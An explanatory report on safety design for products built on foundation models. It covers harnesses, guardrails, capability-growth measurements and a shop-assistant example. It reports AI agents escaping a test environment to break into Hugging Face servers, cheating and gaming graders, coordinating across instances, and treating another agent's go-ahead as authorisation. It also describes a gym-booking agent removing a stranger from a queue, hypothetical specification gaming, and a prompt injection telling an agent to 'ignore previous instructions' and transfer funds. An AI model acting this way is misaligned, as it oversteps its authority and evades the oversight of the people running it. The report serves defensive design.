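# Risks of rapidly advancing foundation model capabilities for system-level safety design

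## What is system-level safety design, and what do fast-improving models change about it?

System-level safety design means arranging an AI model, the software around it, other programs and people so that the whole system avoids harm even when one part fails. The subject has developed around products that companies build on foundation models, which are large AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, that are trained on broad data and can do many different tasks. Companies that build these products usually rent access to a model over the internet instead of making their own. Every few months the model's maker releases a stronger one, while the rest of the product stays the same.

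### The parts around the model

On its own, a foundation model takes in text or images and produces text, so it cannot look up an order or move money. A developer makes such actions possible by supplying tools, which are software functions (such as searching a database or sending an email) that the model calls by writing a request in an agreed format. The harness is the software around the model that gives it information, tools and permissions and carries out its requests. An agent is a system in which a model pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools. The harness sends the model the goal and some background. The model then requests an action, and the harness performs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time or steps.

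Usage of the term "harness" is not settled. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and counts all code and configuration other than the model as part of the harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires an agent loop, tools, management of what the model reads, and control mechanisms such as limits and verification. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, uses the older word "scaffolding" for much the same thing.

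*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight components, from planning and memory to logging and time limits. Two of them, sandboxing and the permission model, are easy to confuse. Sandboxing determines which files, networks and programs the agent can reach. Within those limits, the permission model determines which actions go ahead automatically, which wait for a person's approval and which are forbidden. An agent in an intact sandbox can still delete a file that it had no authority to delete, and an approval rule cannot stop a process that has escaped the sandbox. If a vendor advertises a single "security layer", the buyer cannot tell which of these failures to expect. The paper also separates both controls from a developer's standing instructions to the model, which are only text that the model reads and are not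 enforced.

A guardrail is a check on a model's inputs, intermediate steps or outputs that can block, change or escalate them. *A Reference Architecture for Designing Foundation Model Based Systems* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) puts guardrails at all three points. One might strip personal details from a message before the model receives it, another inspect the data a tool returns, and a third check the finished answer.

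Some guardrails are meant to catch prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material that a model reads so that the model will follow an outsider's instructions. The attack is possible because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page all reach the model as text, and the model may act on any of it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. An agent fetches a web page with a hidden sentence telling it to ignore its previous instructions and transfer funds, and the agent makes the transfer.

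### An example: a shop's assistant

An online shop might use an assistant that reads customers' messages, looks up orders and issues refunds. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The harness combines the message with the shop's refund policy and sends both to the model. The model calls the order-lookup tool, and the harness queries the database and returns the record. The model then calls the refund tool with an order number and an amount. The harness checks the request against any limits the shop has set and passes it to the payment company, and the model writes a reply to the customer. Several organisations are involved in this process.

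| Part | What it does | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Chooses the next step and writes the replies | An AI company, over the internet |
| Harness | Assembles what the model reads, runs the tools, applies limits | The shop's developers, often on top of someone else's framework |
| Order database | Holds names, addresses and purchases | The shop |
| Refund tool | Returns money to a customer's card | A payment company, through a connection that the shop wrote |
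| Guardrails | Screen messages, tool calls and replies | The shop, the AI company or a specialist vendor |
| Staff | Take over the cases that the assistant passes on | The shop |
| Customers' messages | Tell the assistant what the customer wants | Anyone with a browser |

The shop controls only some of these rows and has no control over the last. Lu and colleagues point out that the system's owner, the model's provider and the suppliers of tools and data may share responsibility for a decision. They ask designers to log the inputs and outputs of every part so that someone can trace what happened.

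Three harms are easy to foresee. The assistant can pay out money that the shop does not owe, either through bad judgement or because a message has tricked it. Losses can occur without an attacker, as in the OECD's *AI Chatbot Mismanages Store, Causes Financial Loss and Chaos* (2025), which records an AI system that ran a store's stock and prices and lost money through poor decisions. The assistant can also disclose one customer's order and home address to somebody else. Finally, it can tell a customer something false about what the shop will do. According to Fortune, Air Canada's chatbot told customers about a refund policy that did not exist. The tribunal that heard the dispute treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, according to the University of Sydney (2026), and held the airline responsible for what the chatbot told customers.

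These harms call for different defences. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article in a Syracuse University law journal, discusses a shop whose chatbot gave a customer an invalid discount code. It distinguishes a bot's actual authority (what the business allows it to do) from its apparent authority (what the business has led customers to believe it can do). A cap on the refund tool limits the assistant's actual authority but doesn't stop it from making a false promise in the chat. Disclosure can also result from an action rated low-risk. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) grades actions by how reversible they are, from low-risk queries that only read data to high-risk operations such as payments. An order lookup would count as low-risk because it only reads data, but nobody can take back an address once a stranger has seen it.

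### Why safety belongs to the whole system

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes the classic argument that a more reliable system is not necessarily safer, though engineers often assume it is. She defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, meaning events that involve an unplanned and unacceptable loss. Her example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed on Mars. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, which the engineers had expected. The onboard software treated the signals as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked, but the designers had failed to account for how they would interact. Leveson calls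 this a component interaction accident.

Nobody can therefore assess a part's safety in isolation. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but its safety depends on the plant around it.

The shop's assistant can fail in the same way. Suppose the returns desk refunded the broken kettle this morning, but its records reach the order database only overnight. The model finds no refund on record, so it correctly applies the policy and requests one. The harness confirms that the order exists and that the amount is within the limit, and the payment company processes the valid request. The shop has paid twice, though every part met its specification. A more accurate model would not prevent this, because the fault lies in the delay between the two sets of records.

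Researchers have also measured how much a model's surroundings matter. Gertler and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% on a set of 50 programming tasks in one harness and 12% in another. On safety, they cite preliminary experiments by OpenAI, which found that its models' propensity to compromise computers outside a test's scope can fall more than a hundredfold under a production harness and instructions, compared with its research set-up. OpenAI reported that figure about its own models, from a single evaluation written after they had broken out of a test environment in July 2026, so it does not carry over to other systems. It still suggests that a model's safety score means little without a description of the harness.

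Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, go further and argue that, with a few exceptions, safety questions cannot be asked about a model alone. Their best example is phishing, because a phishing email can read like any other email. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model writing the email never receives, so the model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They confine the argument mainly to misuse, grant that it applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection, and name exceptions such as sexual images of children, which are harmful in any context. A reply from May 2024, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but holds that some interventions make sense in the model and others in the system, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The reply seems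 the better guide for the shop, since a model that resists planted instructions makes every refund somewhat safer, even though it cannot find out whether the kettle is really broken.

### Model-level and system-level failures

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, sort failures by where they mainly arise. Model-level failures concern how a model interprets and pursues a goal. For instance, a model may reach the stated outcome by a method that defeats its purpose, or by giving someone a false impression. System-level failures are weaknesses in the harness, infrastructure, permissions and oversight through which the model acts. They include isolation that leaks, monitoring that detects problems too late, weak authentication (a service does not properly verify who is making a request) and weak authorisation (the service verifies who is making the request but not whether they are allowed what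 they request).

Lu and Bengio describe a case similar to the shop example. An Australian man asked an agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking service did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the queue, though nobody had told it to. The agent's choice of method was a model-level failure, and the missing check was a system-level one. If either failure had not occurred, that person would have kept their place. Lu and Bengio therefore use the label to mark where a failure mainly occurred, not to identify its only cause.

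The distinction is still useful because it shows who can repair what. If the shop's model refunds anyone who complains persistently, the shop can reword its instructions or change supplier, but it cannot retrain the model. If the order-lookup tool returns any order to anyone who types its number, the shop's own developers can fix that in an afternoon, and the fix will remain when the shop changes models. NIST treats human oversight, such as approval of consequential actions, as a separate group of controls. In January 2026, it was still asking respondents how much the effectiveness of all these controls varies with the model's capability.

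### What changes when the model keeps improving

Lu and colleagues at the Australian research agency CSIRO described three design difficulties in 2023, in the first version of their paper. Foundation models are opaque, so a designer cannot tell what a model will do by inspecting its internals and has to rely on testing. Models also improve quickly, so test results describe a model that may soon be replaced. Finally, as models gain abilities, they may absorb the components around them, first connecting other programs and later replacing many of them, so the boundary between the model and the rest of the system keeps moving. A safety analysis that assigns each duty to a named component has to be updated as that boundary moves.

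Ordinary safety engineering developed around stable components. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes how engineers study a system in the setting where people will use it, identify hazards, trace each one back to the failures that could cause it, and add controls. They then write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The decision to deploy is the critical point, and later updates receive less scrutiny. This process has worked well in aviation and healthcare, even through large changes such as the introduction of composite materials in aircraft. But it assumes that engineers can inspect the design and that the component in service is the one they approved.

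Hosted models undermine the second condition. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) contrasts them with ordinary software libraries, where a change comes with a new version number and the developer chooses when to adopt it. A hosted model's provider can alter the model, its safety policies or the system that serves it while the address that the shop's software calls stays the same. The paper cites a measurement by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, with no change of version. The measure counts only code that runs exactly as delivered, so a change in formatting could lower the score as easily as worse programming could. Either change would break software that feeds the output straight into another program.

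Analysing the model once, separately from any product, does not solve the problem. Automotive standards allow engineers to assess a component out of context, but McDermid and colleagues report from experience that this is difficult even for an electric motor, because the analysis must cover every way a designer might install it. A foundation model has far more uses than a motor. The alternative is to repeat the analysis of the whole product, which becomes expensive because, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) observes, any model update, new tool or change to the scaffolding may invalidate the existing evidence.

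*Engineering a Safer World* describes the underlying fault using the researcher Jacques Leplat's term asynchronous evolution, which means that one part of a system changes and the related parts do not change with it. The Ariane 5 rocket flew a different trajectory from Ariane 4 but kept its predecessor's inertial reference software. The new trajectory violated an assumption in that software, and the rocket was lost shortly after launch. In a foundation-model product, the model usually changes while the software around it stays the same. Leveson recommends recording the assumptions behind each safety analysis so that someone can find and recheck them after a change. The shop, for example, would record that its refund limit assumes one request per conversation.

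Leveson's wider method models a system as a set of controls and looks for ways they could fail to keep it safe. This suits these products better than searching for broken parts. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the method to the filters, identity checks, monitoring and incident procedures around a model, because their interactions may produce behaviour that analysing each one separately would not reveal. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) supports the approach but warns that the more detailed the analysis, the more easily people assume that a system that has passed it is safe.

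No analysis will list everything that next year's model might do. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) note in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that a shipbuilder need not predict every cause of sinking in order to provide lifeboats. A daily ceiling on total refunds, which the payment connection enforces and the model cannot alter, works the same way. It limits the shop's loss whether the cause is a misjudgement, a planted instruction or a stale database, and the shop can set the figure without knowing which model it will be renting next year. The shop cannot limit the harm from misdirected addresses or false promises so simply.

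## How fast are capabilities growing, and how much of it can a designer foresee?

A ceiling on refunds limits the shop's losses whichever model it rents, but most other design decisions depend on some belief about what models can do. For instance, the shop might leave an internal web page without a login because nobody expects the assistant to find it. That design relies on an inability assumption, a belief that the model cannot do a certain thing. How long such an assumption stays true depends on how quickly models improve. The most widely used measure of that is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs.

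### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, devised the measure. Its staff assemble a set of tasks, mostly in software, and find out how long skilled people take over each one. Models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve) that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human completion time. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. In symbols:

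p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the model runs, so a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

The 50% threshold is a convention, and it is often the wrong one for safety. If b is 1 and a model's 50% horizon is 40 hours, or one working week, the model succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 10 hours, and at least 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 24 minutes. It also succeeds 5% of the time on tasks that would take a person 19 weeks. (Real curves have other slopes, so these numbers only illustrate the relation.) A shop that relies on its assistant to apply the refund policy needs the 99% figure. An attacker who can keep trying needs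 a much lower success rate, since 20 independent attempts with a 5% chance each give a 64% chance of at least one success. An inability assumption can therefore fail long before the published horizon reaches the length of the task.

### Estimates for software and for cyberattacks

In METR's original dataset, from March 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Growth has been faster since. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) presents METR's latest results for public models, using a suite that includes far longer tasks than the original and more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that in these results the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks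 that take a person about a working week.

The models did worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers rated none of the designs as clearly useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links this to how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded when it succeeds, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in much of what a shop's assistant does, such as calming an angry customer without promising too much.

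The evidence is also weakest for long tasks, because timing people on them is slow and expensive. In the suite METR (2026) released in January, staff had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. The upper bound on the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times with the older suite. METR also found that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks.

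For anyone defending a system, a model's skill at attacking computers matters more than its general programming skill. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tracks this skill using self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. It measures how long a task models can complete with 80% success, where a task's length is the time an expert would need. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the others. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) appeared. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both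 trends. AISI does not know whether they are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

The 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out. But the test is becoming too easy for the strongest models. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. It did so even though AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

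AISI also tests models on attacks against two simulated company networks, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, and it expects that larger budgets would improve the results. A later version of Mythos Preview completed both attacks, one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. The networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them, so the result does not transfer directly to a company with working defences. A designer who watches only for new model names will still miss some of the growth, because an attacker can get further with a revised version of the same model or by paying for more tokens.

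Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, separately estimated slightly slower growth using METR's method with ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm found that these capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

### Falling prices and downloadable models

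An ability threatens a system only if somebody can afford to use it. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, calculated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an example from a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on it for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question.

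Prices fall fastest for abilities that have just appeared. 爱范儿's *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of the same research, puts that early decline at 66% a quarter, or about 75-fold a year, slowing after two years. It also repeats two cautions from Epoch AI, that developers may have trained some models with the benchmarks in mind and that three years of data is too little to establish every trend.

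This undermines a protection for the shop that may not be written down anywhere. Suppose that tricking the assistant into a false refund takes an average of 10,000 tailored messages at 10 cents each. The fraud then costs $1,000, which is more than any kettle is worth. A year later, even if the attacker's model is no more capable, the same messages would cost about $77 at the average rate of decline and about $13 at the faster one.

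Access to these capabilities is also widening. The maker of a closed model runs it on its own computers, where it can watch for misuse and shut down accounts, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it in private. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. If that lag persists, it gives designers a rough warning period. After AISI reports that a leading closed model can carry out some attack, the shop would have about half a year before people could attempt it with an open-weight model that no provider monitors.

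### One year between design reviews

Suppose the shop reviews its assistant's safety once a year. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) between reviews.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber tasks, as of November 2025 | 8 months | about 3 times |
| METR, software tasks, 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | about 3 times |
| Lyptus Research, cyber tasks, since 2024 | 5.7 months | about 4 times |
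| AISI, cyber tasks, as of February 2026 | 4.7 months | about 6 times |
| METR, November 2026 | 3.6 months | about 10 times |

Small differences in the doubling time have a large effect on annual growth. Shortening it from 4.7 to 3.6 months raises the year's growth from about 6 times to about 10, and halving it would square the growth factor. The pace may already have changed. METR studied internal data at Anthropic and estimated in a November 2026 report that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a wide uncertainty range for this estimate, from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI doing AI research. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as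 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

The table shows how much can change between two reviews, but it is not a forecast of what any particular system will do. A tenfold longer horizon does not make the shop's assistant ten times as capable or dangerous. Deciding on a refund takes a person a few minutes, so the assistant may already do it about as well as it ever will. Meanwhile, a stranger's model can carry out longer and longer tasks when probing the shop's website.

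Equal proportional increases in time horizon also vary in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

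How much a newer model helps its user is a separate measure. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, which means they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

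### Lower figures from real work

Companies have begun to publish results from their own daily work, and these are much less impressive than the benchmark horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the figures. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate was 46% in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, it was 35%, up from 13%. With a 50% horizon of one working week, the formula above (with b at 1) would predict about 93% success on a three-hour task.

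*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026 by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with the horizons implied by the same models' benchmark scores (Naam, 2026). At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Naam puts the benchmark-based frontier at 26.7 hours on September 1. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which makes those estimates about 12 and 9 minutes. He attributes the gap to the fact that benchmarks need tasks a program can mark as passed or failed, and so leave out the messiness of real work.

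Naam's figures leave it uncertain how capable the models are. He converts scores on a general index of benchmarks into METR-style horizons, and critics have questioned whether that index is the right measure. They have also suggested that some tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks that researchers hand over cannot be done as stated, no model can succeed on 80% of them. But the gap is too large to attribute to impossible tasks alone without better evidence, and other results also suggest a gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

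OpenAI's data still support fast growth. Its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October (35%) than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March (23%). Unless researchers had started giving them easier work, the length of task they could complete at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. At 80% success, Naam finds much slower growth between June and October than the forecasts implied. Both findings can be true. Together they are a concern for safety, because agents may be gaining the ability to complete longer tasks occasionally, which is enough for a persistent attacker, faster than they are gaining the reliability a shop needs.

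Other critics doubt the trend line itself. *How to game the METR plot* argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves just one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the trend. METR also tends to add models that it expects to advance the frontier. The trend holds up well against a different weakness, which is that METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although some people failed and some times are guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried that uncertainty through the calculation in November 2026, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

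The horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could change too if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested. The reanalysis uses METR's tasks, so it doesn't address Naam's complaint that the tasks are unlike real work.

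### What a designer can and cannot foresee

Designers can foresee the broad trend. All estimates since 2024 put the doubling time for the length of tasks models can complete, known as the time horizon, at well under a year, and prices have fallen steeply. Experts can forecast the horizon to within a factor of about two. When Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours, METR's Ajeya Cotra predicted 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Her *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reported that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had reached about 12 hours. By November the best models could complete tasks of roughly a working week, near the top of her range, though the set of tasks used to measure this had changed. Designers can therefore plan for next year's models, including those attackers use, to complete longer tasks for less money.

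These charts don't show which particular ability will appear, or when. Models' capabilities are uneven. The OpenAI agents that succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs managed only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. AISI likewise notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. The time a task takes a person is therefore a poor guide to the order in which models gain abilities. The shop's refund limit assumes one request per conversation, and a model that splits a large refund into two smaller requests would defeat it. A person could think of that in a minute, but the shop can't tell from a model's time horizon whether its current model already can, or whether the next one will.

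The trend is more useful for deciding how often to recheck assumptions. If the horizon doubles about every four months, it doubles three times between annual reviews. To learn whether a specific assumption still holds, the shop has to test each new model on the task in question, with a generous token budget and many attempts, and count even rare successes. It also has to decide, in the safety case, how much margin to leave for abilities that these tests miss.

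## How can a better model make an unchanged system more dangerous?

A stronger model can increase the total harm in five ways, even though it usually makes the shop's assistant more useful and often more accurate. The new model may have an ability that the design assumed it lacked, or it may find a route to its goal that nobody considered. Copies of it may begin to work together. The shop's owners may trust it to do more. Attackers may also get better models, which endangers the shop even if it keeps its old model.

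### An inability assumption expires

What an assistant can do depends on the access the harness gives it and on its ability to use that access. The shop's developers set the access, but the ability can change when they replace the model. Suppose the assistant can run short scripts to work out delivery charges. The machine that runs them can also change the stock database, because a developer once used the same password for both. For a year this access does no harm, because the model cannot write a working database command. Then the developers replace it with a model that can. When a customer asks for a kettle that has sold out, the new model raises the stock count from 0 to 1 so that the order goes through. The shop has now sold a kettle it does not have, even though nobody changed the assistant's permissions.

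Developers may leave a database unprotected because they assume the model lacks the skill to change it. A new model that has the skill makes this assumption false, even though the rest of the design hasn't changed. Some developers make this kind of argument explicitly in a safety case, but most assumptions about what a model can't do go unwritten because developers don't notice they are making them.

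Ordinary testing does not reveal the change. Before switching models, the shop checks that the assistant still refunds broken kettles and refuses to refund undamaged ones. A model that can write database commands passes all these tests, perhaps with a higher score than before. To find the assumption that no longer holds, the shop would have to test for things the assistant should be unable to do, and test many times. If a new model takes a harmful shortcut in 1 conversation in 10,000, a tester who tries 100 conversations has a 99% chance of missing it. In a shop with 1,000 conversations a day, it will happen about every ten days.

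Many assumptions about what a model can't do depend on how much effort the task takes. An unlisted web address or a tedious 12-step form keeps most people out because few would bother to find the address or complete the form. A model can do either for a few cents' worth of tokens.

### The model finds a route that nobody considered

A model can also cause harm with access and skills that the shop knew it had. Suppose the shop rates its assistant by the share of complaints it closes within a day. The designers expected it to answer questions and issue refunds. A stronger model might discover that if it marks a parcel as lost in transit, which it has permission to do, the warehouse software sends a replacement and closes the complaint automatically. The customer is happy and the rating improves, but the shop has given away a product and filed a false claim against its courier.

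The Australian government's cyber security agency calls shortcuts of this kind specification gaming, because they achieve the stated objective in a way the user did not intend (ASD, 2026). Better planning makes them more likely, since a model that can examine more routes will also find more that its owner would reject. A rating based only on the outcome does not separate those routes from the good ones.

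A model's persistence adds to the danger. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and as they spent more effort on reasoning, some tried increasingly risky actions outside the task.

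Most of the agents already had the right answer, which they had obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to make that answer look legitimate to the grading software. Much of this effort was pointless because the software never checked how they had found the answer.

The risk to the shop is greatest when a customer wants something the policy forbids and the assistant has been told to leave no complaint open. If passing the case to staff counts as success, the model has an acceptable way to stop.

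### Separate instances begin to cooperate

The shop runs hundreds of instances of one model at once, each in its own conversation. Its limits depend on the instances acting separately. Suppose each instance may refund at most $50 per conversation and can add notes to a customer's record. A customer claims that a $120 coffee machine is broken. The first instance pays $50 and writes that the customer is still owed $70 and should start a new chat. The second reads the note and pays $50, and a third pays the last $20. If the claim was false, the shop has lost $120, and the log of each conversation looks normal.

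To coordinate, agents need only a shared place to leave messages, which most companies' records and files provide, and the ability to use it. At OpenAI, agents that were meant to work independently began coordinating on May 12, when one left a note in a shared software service asking the others for a missing file. Lu and Bengio report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI believes the habit of coordinating carried over from training in which agents work in teams.

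Cooperation also weakened some agents' restraint. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems, and paused. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although no agent had the authority to give it. Other agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. In the shop, a note in a customer's record could have the same effect as the go-ahead if an instance mistook it for a manager's decision.

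The evidence for this mechanism comes mainly from one incident, which involved an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. Anthropic found no coordination between instances when its own models attacked real systems during tests.

### Owners trust the model with more

An assistant that makes a mistake every day keeps its owners careful. Once mistakes become rare, the shop has good reason to send it more work and to stop checking its decisions, at first the small ones and then larger ones. A simple sum shows the effect:

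expected harm per day = tasks per day × chance of harm per task × cost per harm

Suppose the assistant handles only small refunds at first. After an upgrade, the shop gives it five times as many tasks and lets it place orders with suppliers.

| | Tasks per day | Chance of harm per task | Cost per harm | Expected harm per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, small refunds | 1,000 | 0.1% | $100 | $100 |
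| Better model, wider permissions | 5,000 | 0.01% | $5,000 | $2,500 |

The better model makes mistakes a tenth as often, but the expected harm is 25 times higher because it handles five times as many tasks and each mistake costs 50 times as much (5 × 0.1 × 50 = 25). Greater accuracy alone could hardly make up for this, since the model would have to cause harm in only 4 tasks in a million, 250 times less often than the first model, to bring the expected harm back to $100 a day. The shop would get the same result at the better model's current error rate by limiting the cost of each mistake to $200.

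The expansion can still be a good decision even though it raises expected harm. If each task saves the shop $2, its daily gain after losses rises from $1,900 to $7,500. But the shop gets all the savings, while some of the harm falls on other people, such as a customer whose address the assistant discloses.

The average also doesn't show how the losses are spread over time. The better model causes harm about once every two days, compared with daily for the first, so staff see fewer warning signs. And because all the instances share the same weaknesses, they can make mistakes at the same time. The average would be the same if 100 harms occurred on one day in every 200, but that day would cost $500,000.

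An owner might plausibly widen an agent's permissions after it builds a good record, but none of the year's best-documented incidents shows this happening. ASD advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to avoid giving them broad access. Following that advice limits the damage each failure can do, however good the model's record is.

### Attackers get better models

The risk can rise even if the shop refuses every upgrade. The chance of harm per task depends on who writes the messages, and an attacker with a stronger model can write more persuasive messages while the assistant gets no better at resisting them. The attacker can also bypass the assistant and search the rest of the shop's website for weaknesses.

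In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, with attackers exploiting familiar weaknesses more quickly. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, organisations in several sectors had reported attackers combining software that security professionals built for testing defences with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models.

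None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the NCSC found that the tools offered nothing a typical attacker could not already obtain. But the tools made the attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper. An agent can now find in minutes a forgotten key or an unprotected interface that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The shop's internal page, which has no login, is one such weakness.

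The NCSC judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. It also found them noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warned that future tools might be stealthier. Its sample may underrepresent quiet attacks, because organisations can report only the attacks they notice.

A week later the NCSC published a more urgent warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test AISI has built, in which the testers had planted no flaw for them to find. The NCSC now wants organisations to expose less to the internet and to install security updates within hours. Fixing well-known weaknesses would have protected the shop from the attacks the NCSC described in November, but the December result suggests that this may not be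 enough for long.

### Four incidents of 2026

Much of what is known about the year's failures comes from the companies whose models caused them. Besides OpenAI's account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes test machines connected to the internet by mistake. The other two cases, a gym booking and a false tip to the police, became known largely through the press.

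| Incident | Task | Design assumption that failed | Harm | Delay in detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Exploit a flaw in test software and retrieve a secret code | Agents could reach neither the internet nor one another | Agents broke into OpenAI's research systems and dozens of Hugging Face servers, and obtained some private data | 54 days from the first unintended internet access to the alert |
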